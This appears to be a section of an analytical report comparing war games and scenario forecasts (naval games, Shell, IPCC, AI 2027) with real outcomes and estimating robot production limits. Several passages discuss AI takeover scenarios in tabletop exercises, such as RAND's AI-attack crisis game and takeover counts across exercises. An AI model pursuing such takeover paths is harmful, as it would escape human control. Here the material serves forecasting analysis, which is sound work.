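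### The dash across the Pacific

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College played more than 300 games, many of them about a war with Japan. An early version of War Plan Orange, the American plan for that war, called for the battle fleet to sail straight across the Pacific to rescue the Philippines. The distance from Hawaii to Manila is nearly 5,000 nautical miles.

Players who tried this had to take their fuel with them and fight off attacks on the way. If they arrived, they had nowhere to repair their largest battleships if these were damaged, and a 1922 treaty prevented the United States from fortifying new bases in the Philippines or Guam. Japan's fleet fought close to home and could return to its own docks. An American fleet that seemed stronger than Japan's in Hawaii might therefore be weaker by the time it reached Manila.

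In the mid-1930s the navy adopted a slower plan to capture islands along the way and use them as bases. Edward Miller's history *War Plan Orange* (1991) shows that planners had argued over the quick dash for decades, and that staff studies of fuel, ships and bases strongly influenced the change. The games helped because officers who played them experienced the shortage instead of reading about it. Many of those officers later held senior commands.

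The real war went more like the slower plan. American troops landed in the Philippines in October 1944, almost three years after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A huge fleet of tankers, repair ships and floating docks supported them. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said the games had prepared the navy for everything except Japan's suicide attacks. He gave the games too much credit, since many players had expected one great battle between battleships to decide the war.

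Players at Newport repeatedly played out a war against Japan for two decades, under changing rules. This gave them an advantage over players of a single game, because they could see which problem kept coming back whatever they tried.

### Refloating a fleet

In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. The American side's task was to defeat an unnamed enemy in the Persian Gulf using new methods that depended on fast communications and better information.

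Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side in the war game. He sent orders by motorcycle so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked their ships with large numbers of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded 16 ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise.

Van Riper objected that the organisers then prevented him from fighting properly. They told him, for instance, to move air defences out of the way of American landings, and his staff received orders that contradicted his own. He stepped back from his command during the exercise and later complained that the organisers had scripted it to confirm ideas they already held.

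The commanders denied rigging the result. They pointed out that Millennium Challenge was an experiment with many parts as well as a contest, and that thousands of real soldiers and marines were waiting to practise landings on fixed dates. Ending everything after the first attack would have wasted the remaining two weeks. This is a fair reason for refloating the ships, but it doesn't justify presenting the later victory as evidence that the new methods worked. The organisers conceded in their final report that they had eventually constrained the enemy so much that the ending was scripted.

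Restoring the fleet also removed a logistical problem. A real navy needs years to build a carrier, so a commander who had just lost one would have to choose between waiting for another from a distant ocean and going on without it. The players never had to make that choice. AI scenarios can skip the consequences of a loss in the same way, for example by having a company recover from a stolen model or a destroyed datacentre between one chapter and the next.

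### Missiles for Taiwan

Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham published *The First Battle of the Next War* in January 2023 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They played a war game of a 2026 Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, with different assumptions. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

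The American side also typically used up its whole stock of long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. Making new ones takes nearly two years, according to a related CSIS study, Seth Jones's *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), so in a battle lasting a few weeks, the United States could use only the missiles it had already bought.

Supply problems limited China as well. Its troops had to cross about 100 miles of sea, and once the defenders had sunk enough landing ships, the soldiers already ashore couldn't get the reinforcements and ammunition they needed. Taiwan couldn't count on deliveries during the attack either, because it had no land borders like those Ukraine's allies had used to send weapons throughout the war.

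The 24 runs are more convincing evidence of a missile shortage than one game would be, because the shortage persisted when other assumptions changed. The share of runs the United States won isn't an estimate of its chance of winning a real war, because the designers chose how many runs to give each set of assumptions. Playing the pessimistic versions twice as often would have lowered that share. Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that analysts shouldn't reuse combat games to study deterrence or escalation, because military and political questions require different information.

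### Exercises about AI

In AI war games, players usually have to follow a technical race and handle a political crisis, often within a single day. Most of the published findings are about the politics.

*AI 2027* compares its task to predicting a third world war, and calls the attempt worthwhile for the same reason that the American military games a war over Taiwan. Its tabletop exercise begins in April 2027 of the story, so it skips the years in which companies order transformers and apply for permits, and players start with datacentres already built. The scenario doesn't report its roughly 25 exercises individually, so outsiders can't tell how often a late delivery or a slow agency changed the ending.

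*Intelligence Rising* is an older game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. They choose policies, invest in research and try to reach more advanced AI before their rivals, while facilitators decide whether risky actions succeed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

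These are useful observations about bargaining, though they come from facilitators' recollections rather than a controlled experiment. The game is less informative about delay. Investment in research stands in for the work of building and powering datacentres, and the few people who play a government can agree on a treaty in minutes, while real diplomats might need a year and their parliament could then reject it.

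In RAND's narrower *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants act as senior American security officials and advise the president during an AI crisis. The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND described in 2025, begins with machines attacking people and a cyberattack on infrastructure. At first nobody knows whether a foreign government, terrorists or an AI is responsible, and the players' preferred response depends heavily on which they suspect. RAND recommends faster ways to investigate such attacks, sturdier infrastructure, and plans and legal powers agreed in advance.

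This format represents one kind of friction well, because the players have to argue with each other while they lack information. It shows little of what happens after they decide. If they agree to disconnect a group of datacentres, an electricity company still has to find the right switches and someone with the authority to use them, and hospitals may depend on those datacentres.

All three formats probably let human institutions act too quickly. This favours the AI in some games and the people opposing it in others. A president who can shut down a company in one move has an easier job than a real one, but so does a company that can train and deploy a new model without waiting for parts.

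### What a game can and can't establish

If an AI took over in 20 of 25 exercises, that would not show that the chance of takeover is 80%. Even if the exercises were a random sample of possible futures, so few of them would leave a range of roughly 60% to 90%. They aren't a random sample, because the same organisers wrote the rules and chose where the story began. If the organisers assume that every datacentre opens on time, running more exercises will produce no evidence about late datacentres.

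Players also behave differently in games than in a real crisis, because nobody loses a job or a city and people who come to an exercise about an AI crisis expect to have one. Officials told GAO that war games aren't predictive and that no single game should justify a major decision. They recommended running games in series and combining them with other methods, such as computer models and live exercises. Becca Wasser, who ran a gaming laboratory at the Center for a New American Security, says in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that two participants in the same game can come away with different lessons.

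A single game can still reveal a move or a dependency that nobody had considered. With one attack, Van Riper showed that a fleet built around modern communications might be vulnerable to an opponent using motorcycles and small boats. Someone could then check whether real ships had the same weakness. We learn much less from a game that reveals no weakness, because the players may not have thought of the right attack, or the rules may not have allowed it.

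AI exercises could reveal more dependencies if the organisers made every player face practical obstacles. A company that ordered chips might receive them two turns later, with the umpire drawing the length of the delay from records of real projects. A regulator might have to hire engineers before it could inspect anything, and an AI that wanted robots would need mechanics to keep them running. The organisers could play the same opening with and without these rules and compare whose plans failed first.

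The military has begun to build games around production. A 2026 War on the Rocks article described two prototypes that combined players with computer models, one about buying equipment during a war and the other about supplying an important region. A version for AI scenarios could start with an order for 500 electrical transformers and make an AI company, its competitors and grid operators compete for them.

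## How past scenarios compare with what happened

A war game can reveal a shortage that nobody had thought of, but the only way to tell whether a scenario's dates are right is to wait and compare them with events. People have written detailed scenarios since the 1960s, so there are old ones to check, and enough time has passed since *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 to check its opening.

Scenarios can be wrong for reasons other than delay. If late parts and slow permits caused most of the errors in past scenarios, critics have good reason to expect the same errors in AI scenarios. But adding everyday delays and costs to a scenario won't correct errors that have other causes.

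### Why planning scenarios are hard to score

*Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) emphasises that planning scenarios are not predictions. If an oil company writes four, at least three won't happen, and that doesn't mean the team made a mistake.

Counting the hits doesn't help much either. Suppose a team writes three scenarios every two years, and each has a 10% chance of looking prescient later. After 20 years the team will have written 30 scenarios, and people will remember the about three that look prescient.

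A better test is whether people made better decisions with a scenario than they would have made without it. Experiments with students suggest that scenarios can help, but researchers can't observe how a company that used scenarios would have handled the same crisis without them.

### Shell and the oil shock

The most famous planning scenarios come from Royal Dutch/Shell. In the early 1970s, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack wrote stories for its senior executives about how the oil business might change. Shell's planners had previously relied on forecasts. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that these worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, then failed more often and sometimes spectacularly. He thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right. Planners made them by assuming that tomorrow would resemble today, so the forecasts failed just when a warning would have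 been most useful.

Pierre Wack's planning team at Shell saw that demand for oil was rising every year and that most of the extra supply would have to come from the Persian Gulf. Some Gulf states already earned more from oil than they could spend, so they had little reason to pump more. In 1972 the team told managers that the comfortable future they were planning for would take three miracles at once. Companies would have to find enormous amounts of new oil, the producing countries would have to sell as much as customers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supplies. In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers cut their output, and within about three months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

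The business magazine strategy+business credits Shell's scenarios with warning its directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. That record is impressive, but the team wrote several scenarios at a time for decades, which gave it many chances to be right. Wack also wasn't the only person to warn of an oil crisis in 1973. That April, James Akins of the US State Department published "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here" in *Foreign Affairs*.

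The early scenarios also may not have changed much of what Shell did. Wack later judged that only about a third of the company's important decision centres had acted on them. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) think that Shell's later scenarios, even if less brilliant, had a far deeper impact because senior leaders took more ownership of them. By Wack's own standard, the scenarios' influence on Shell matters more than whether he foresaw the shock, since his aim was to change the picture of the world in a manager's head (Polytechnique Insights, *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*). Harvard Business Review (2013) agrees that Shell's method was never really about prediction.

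Ordinary delays did not make Shell's oil scenario wrong, and if anything, events moved quickly. But Shell itself was slow to respond. Its planners needed more than a year to find a version that managers would take seriously, and even then many managers carried on as before. A scenario can be right about events but wrong about how quickly its readers will respond, which is a problem for anyone hoping an AI scenario will prompt governments to act in time.

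### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright used a panel of judges to score the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be both good and on time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but in every other field the figure was below 50%. Kahn and Wiener expected home computers, pocket phones and satellite broadcasts direct to people's houses. They also expected individual flying platforms, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and human hibernation lasting months or years.

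Albright attributes the good results in computing to long, steady trends in the underlying technology. Chips became cheaper year after year, and each fall in price made new products possible. The other inventions mostly lacked such a trend, and each needed its own breakthrough.

Delay explains some of the failures, but probably not most of the memorable ones. Street lamps provide light at night for much less money than artificial moons would. Nobody knows how to make a person hibernate for a year, so faster permits wouldn't help. The panel's 2000 deadline also makes it hard to separate late inventions from bad ideas, since both count as failures. Some entries were vague enough to argue about. For example, a dishwasher arguably counts as more mechanised housekeeping.

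If forecasts about computing again prove more accurate than others, *AI 2027* should do better on its early steps, which take place in datacentres, than on its later ones, which take place in factories. The comparison is limited because Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts extended trends already under way, whereas the jump to superintelligence in 2027 requires AI research to go far faster than any earlier trend.

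### Climate scenarios

Climate scientists need to know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, but nobody can forecast that a century ahead. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published 40 emissions scenarios built around four storylines. One storyline described a rich world with fast growth and rapid technological change. The IPCC declined to say how probable any of the scenarios was.

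Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised this approach in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). They drew on the same psychology as the Linda problem to argue that detailed storylines make readers too sure that events will stay within the range of the stories. Leaving out the probabilities doesn't prevent this, because readers supply their own. Morgan and Keith preferred to estimate a range for each important quantity, such as emissions in 2050, and then work backwards to what could cause the extremes.

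In 2007, Michael Raupach and colleagues reported that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in even the IPCC's most fossil-fuel-intensive scenario. Later data put the growth back within the range of the IPCC's scenarios, but many forecasters had still underestimated how quickly China would build power stations, steelworks and cities.

A later dispute concerned RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gases add 8.5 watts of heating to every square metre of the Earth by 2100. Its designers assumed a large population, slow technical progress and heavy coal use, and placed it near the top of the range for a world without climate policy. Many researchers then used it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nobody took special action.

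Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that RCP8.5 required coal use to increase fivefold by the end of the century, while actual coal use had levelled off and clean energy was getting cheaper. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, which would still be bad, instead of nearly 5°C. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied the same year that RCP8.5 had matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1% and remained the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land-use emissions and that fossil fuel emissions were heading for a much lower path.

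Both sides could accept RCP8.5 as a stress test. An engineer designing a sea wall may reasonably ask what happens in a very hot world, and the climate could also react to emissions more strongly than expected. The problem was that people used RCP8.5 as the default future.

The climate scenario RCP8.5 was wrong mainly because it assumed that clean energy would improve slowly. This is close to the opposite of ignoring delays, so moving everything in the scenario later would have made it less accurate.

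### What 2026 looks like

The planning scenarios provide little evidence about the dates in AI scenarios. A better test is *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He later used the same method for *AI 2027*.

He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and said that anyone who criticized him for this should produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better. In 2025, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date might mistake the essay for a garbled but reasonable history of the previous four years.

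The essay describes chatbots in 2022, followed in 2023 by enormous hype and enough revenue to cover the cost of training the models. By 2025, companies have lost interest in making models bigger and instead make them run for longer before they answer. In 2026, AI assistants become useful for serious work and the stock market booms, but world economic growth hasn't sped up. All of this is close to what happened.

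In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a grader found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 that were definite enough to score.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much. Some of the predictions were also easy, such as that the hype would build. But every prediction marked wrong was fairly speculative, and the share marked right fell from seven out of nine to seven out of sixteen as the predictions reached further into the future. The technical predictions generally did better than those about society, and if anything they underestimated what AI would be able to do.

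One of the clearest misses in Kokotajlo's story concerns an ordinary delay, the time it takes to build chip factories. In the story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has built many new factories. The grader counted seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo knew about the delay, since he remarks that new factories take time to build when a new shortage begins in the 2026 part of the story, but he underestimated it by several years.

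Kokotajlo agreed in an interview with Clara Collier that he had overestimated how fast factories get built (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). She then suggested that people who expect fast AI progress generally underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this but now considers it a myth. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and there were billions. He had also predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive soon and that AI would not yet have raised economic growth.

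His reply is only partly convincing. His caution about cars counts in his favour, but as Collier pointed out, the spread of chatbots differs from building things, because a billion people can start using a website without new construction. The essay contains few predictions about construction, and the main one was wrong in the direction that critics would expect. One miss is too little evidence to establish or rule out a general bias.

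The largest miss concerned propaganda rather than construction. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to transform politics and divide the internet into separate territories, one with its own Christian email service and social network. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. His usual explanation was that governments, companies and political campaigns had been slower to use the technology than he had feared, which would be friction. But he was no longer sure of this, and thought the propaganda might even be as widespread as he had predicted, with outsiders unable to measure it. Technology companies also became less interested in policing opinion, and some changed political sides, which removed part of the motive for separate networks.

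Other events happened earlier than the story predicted. The story has America restricting chip exports to China by 2024, but the restrictions began in 2022. It has an AI playing the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but a system called Cicero did something close to that in 2022, though its human opponents didn't know they were playing a machine. Adding a standard delay to the whole story would have made its prediction about chip factories more accurate and these two predictions less accurate.

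### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its own newer scenario, AI 2027, several times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported the first results in February. It estimates a pace for each number in the story, where a pace of 1 means that events are on schedule. If the story has a score rising by 20 points in a year and it actually rises by 10, the pace is 0.5.

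They concluded that progress on the story's numerical predictions was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when its valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
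| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

(SWE-bench Verified is a test made from real software problems. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, so by the middle of the year AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain.)

The 65% depends on how the average is taken. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, and the AI Futures Project averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. The result for one of the other measures depends on which of the team's predictions is used. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was at 104% of the pace of a typical path from the team's forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace on a graph that the team had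 published, which contained an error.

In the story, superintelligence arrives after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, it would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. The team also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they moved the date to mid-2030. Scaling the timeline this way assumes that every stage is delayed by the same proportion, and there is no strong reason to expect that.

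In July 2026 the team added a note saying that newer data pointed to about 75%, which would shorten the 51 months to 44 and bring the date forward to late 2028. By August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the estimate was between 70% and 90%. Some of this rise may have come from dropping the story's older predictions, including its inaccurate ones about mid-2025 test scores. But revenue had also kept growing faster than predicted.

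Everyday delays and costs mostly don't seem to explain why the real world ran behind the scenario. Test scores don't require permits, and the valuation depended on investors. Another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was well behind mainly because the team had decided that its estimate for the start of 2025 was too high. Meanwhile, growth in computing power, which needs chips, buildings and electricity, was mostly on schedule. The possible exception was the size of the largest training run, which outsiders can't measure well. This is some evidence against the view that the team ignored logistics, but companies had probably begun most of the datacentres that opened in 2025 before the scenario came out.

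The predictions about institutions were less accurate. In the scenario's mid-2026, the Chinese government merges its leading AI projects and gives them priority in getting chips. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts this as more of a miss, because the team would probably have heard if it had happened. Real security also lagged behind the scenario. By then the fictional OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The team doesn't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that standard, partly because neither is secure against today's AI agents. Both misses fit the idea that large organisations move slowly, but they might also have other causes. For example, China's leaders may not want a single national project.

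The scenario also got some everyday problems right. In it, the AI agents of 2025 bungle simple jobs and struggle to find users outside programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably count both predictions as correct.

The team chose the measures and graded its own predictions, so someone else might have reached a different figure. But it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and its first assessment was unflattering.

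### Back towards 2027

The team also changed its forecasts. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over all of a company's coding was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it to November 2027. In the August update, he, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead gave the following dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

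| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agree about how soon it could happen, and differ by 40 years about how late it could be.

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In *AI 2027*, it happens in late summer of that year. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

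The main reason was a report that METR had published five days earlier. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, gaining about 29 points a year on an index that combines many tests, up from about 15. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be speeding up progress to roughly 1.7 times its earlier rate. In the scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress by this much until five months later.

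This was a large surprise, because in August even the most aggressive version of the team's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues forecast from the new figure in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a superhuman researcher by July or September 2027. Their full model, restricted to the runs that matched the new figure, gave February 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

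The new forecast relies heavily on one report about one company. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this. The 80% figure is an acknowledged guess, and the forecast has moved so far in three months that it could move back.

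Even so, the revision shows that adding time to a forecast is not always the safe correction. In 2025 Lifland had forecast superhuman coding for 2030, about two years later than his model's output, and in August he was glad he had been cautious. By November, the most important thing the team's model had missed was an acceleration.

### Were other forecasters too fast or too slow?

Most forecasters expected slower progress than *AI 2027* did, so the scenario doesn't look like ordinary hype, even though actual progress was only 75% as fast as it predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had made forecasts of his own, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general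 public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

| Prediction | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
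| Coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

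Todd attributes his errors partly to caution. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Some critics of AI did worse. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's success in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

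Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, but even its revenue forecast was too low. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The revenue figures matter for the argument about friction because customers must approve a budget, sign a contract and find a use for the product before a company can collect money. Despite these delays, the money arrived sooner than nearly everyone predicted. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds none. AI companies' sales can multiply from a small base without changing the world economy much.

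Todd's comparison is limited because he chose the forecasts himself, and two of the six rows in the table are scores on tests with known answers, which favour fast machines. Solving an open problem in mathematics is far more impressive, but it doesn't require transporting goods either.

### What can't be graded yet

All the predictions graded so far come from the part of *AI 2027* that was easier to forecast. The scenario mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026, and Wack would have expected such forecasts to do well until something broke the trend. The team has checked test scores, revenues, valuations and computing power. Of these, only computing power involves much construction, and people already knew how to build the datacentres.

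The steps with the most friction, such as the robot factories, don't begin until 2028, so a pace of 75% so far can't show whether the forecast of a million robots a month by the end of that year is slightly too early or 20 years too early. *What 2026 looks like* doesn't help much either, because it stops before any catastrophe and its one big prediction about building factories was the one that proved too early.

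Kokotajlo partly accepts this. He told Collier that his record should count as some evidence but not settle the matter, and that *AI 2027* may be harder to get right because it passes through more technological changes, including the intelligence explosion. The METR report is stronger evidence about the intelligence explosion than any of the earlier grades, since it concerns how fast AI is speeding up AI research. It doesn't cover factories, because the index it uses consists of tests that a model can take inside a datacentre.

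The AI Futures Project's list of things to watch in 2026 has the same gap. The team planned to follow studies of how much AI helps researchers, company revenues and valuations, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and other test scores. None of these would show that an electrical transformer was delivered late or that a robot sat idle. Anyone who wants to check the second half of the scenario could start recording other numbers now, such as how many robots factories make each month, how long the robots run before needing repair, and how many months a new factory waits for power.

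## How fast factories, permits and adoption move

Some of these numbers already exist, at least as estimates. Researchers have counted robots and timed factory construction, and survey companies have asked people how often they use AI at work. This evidence shows how fast people build when they are in a hurry, but not how fast a superintelligence could build. *AI 2027* predicts that its AIs will multiply that human speed by about five.

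### What counts as a robot

In the race ending, factories are making a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. Epoch AI published a study in April 2026 estimating how many robots the world makes now and how quickly output has been growing.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
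| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

On the broadest count, the world already makes nearly 50 million robots a year, or about four million a month, which is four times as many as the scenario needs. But most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners. Output would have to grow 18-fold if only humanoids, quadrupeds and arms are counted, and 750-fold if only humanoids are.

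The million in *AI 2027* falls between these extremes, because it includes driverless vehicles and many robots that can't move around and are closer to machine tools. The scenario doesn't give the proportions. A month's output of 50,000 humanoids and 950,000 vehicles and machine tools would be much easier to reach than a million humanoids, and both would fit the text. Vacuum cleaners wouldn't count, because the scenario depends on machines good enough to build more factories.

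If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, it would reach a million a month around spring 2030. Epoch AI doesn't trust that trend, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. It has more confidence in the trend for quadrupeds, which companies buy for inspection and security work. Chinese firms now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600.

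China's government is trying to create the missing demand for humanoids. According to the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*, it launched a programme in June 2026 to move them into factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops, and wants enough capacity by the end of the year to deploy tens of thousands. The six-month trend would give roughly the same number for 2026 (about 64,000). If every robot in the scenario were a humanoid, its factories would make that many in about two days.

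### What a war does to production

Demand for robots that could do most manual work would be almost unlimited. To estimate how production would respond, Epoch AI looked at cases in which a war suddenly created demand for complicated goods. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
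| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI uses a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. Quadruped robot output now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2-fold to 5-fold annual growth, so output would double every five to eight months instead of every ten.

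These growth rates are far below what the scenario would need if all its robots were humanoids. Epoch AI assumes that growth in humanoid production will slow a little and that output will rise to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Reaching 12 million a year by the end of 2028 would then require 60-fold growth in one year. American rubber production, the fastest case in the table, grew less than fivefold a year, and building that industry took four years even with enormous government funding.

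Epoch AI is unsure whether using the wars as a comparison makes its estimate too high or too low. A machine that replaces human labour could be worth much more to its makers than a tank was, so they would spend more to remove each obstacle. But a wartime government can order a car company to stop making cars.

### Factories and gearboxes

Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI thinks a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries it would take two years or more. After putting up the building, which is the easier part, the company has to install and test precision machines, work out the production process and train people to run it.

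Converting an existing car plant in the West takes 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts buying car factories in February 2028 and expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year, which leaves no more than five months for conversion. The race ending allows until December, which could be enough time for one round of conversions at ordinary human speed.

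A humanoid factory should produce about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, and a car factory produces about 0.1 cars. So the team's estimate that a tenth of America's car factories could make 100,000 robots a month looks reasonable as far as floor space goes.

Parts are a bigger problem. Motors spin fast but with little force, so most of a robot's joints need a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for strength. Load-bearing joints such as the thigh use planetary reducers, and factories worldwide make about three million of those a year. A fairly basic humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every other industry went without. The supply of another type, used in elbows, sets the same limit. Converting a tenth of America's car factories to make humanoids would take more than twice the world's current output of these gearboxes.

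Other parts would run short soon after. The small gears used in wrists would limit output to about a million humanoids a year, and torque sensors would limit it to 1.25 million. Data on these parts are poor, though, and the true limits are probably higher. Robots with good hands would need more of everything. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

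None of these limits is permanent. Reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and thinks it could grow 10-fold to 30-fold if demand rose very sharply. Making twelve million humanoids a year would require 24 times the present output.

### Estimates for 2030

Epoch AI then supposes that demand rises hugely at the end of 2027 and asks what yearly rate factories could reach three years later.

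| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

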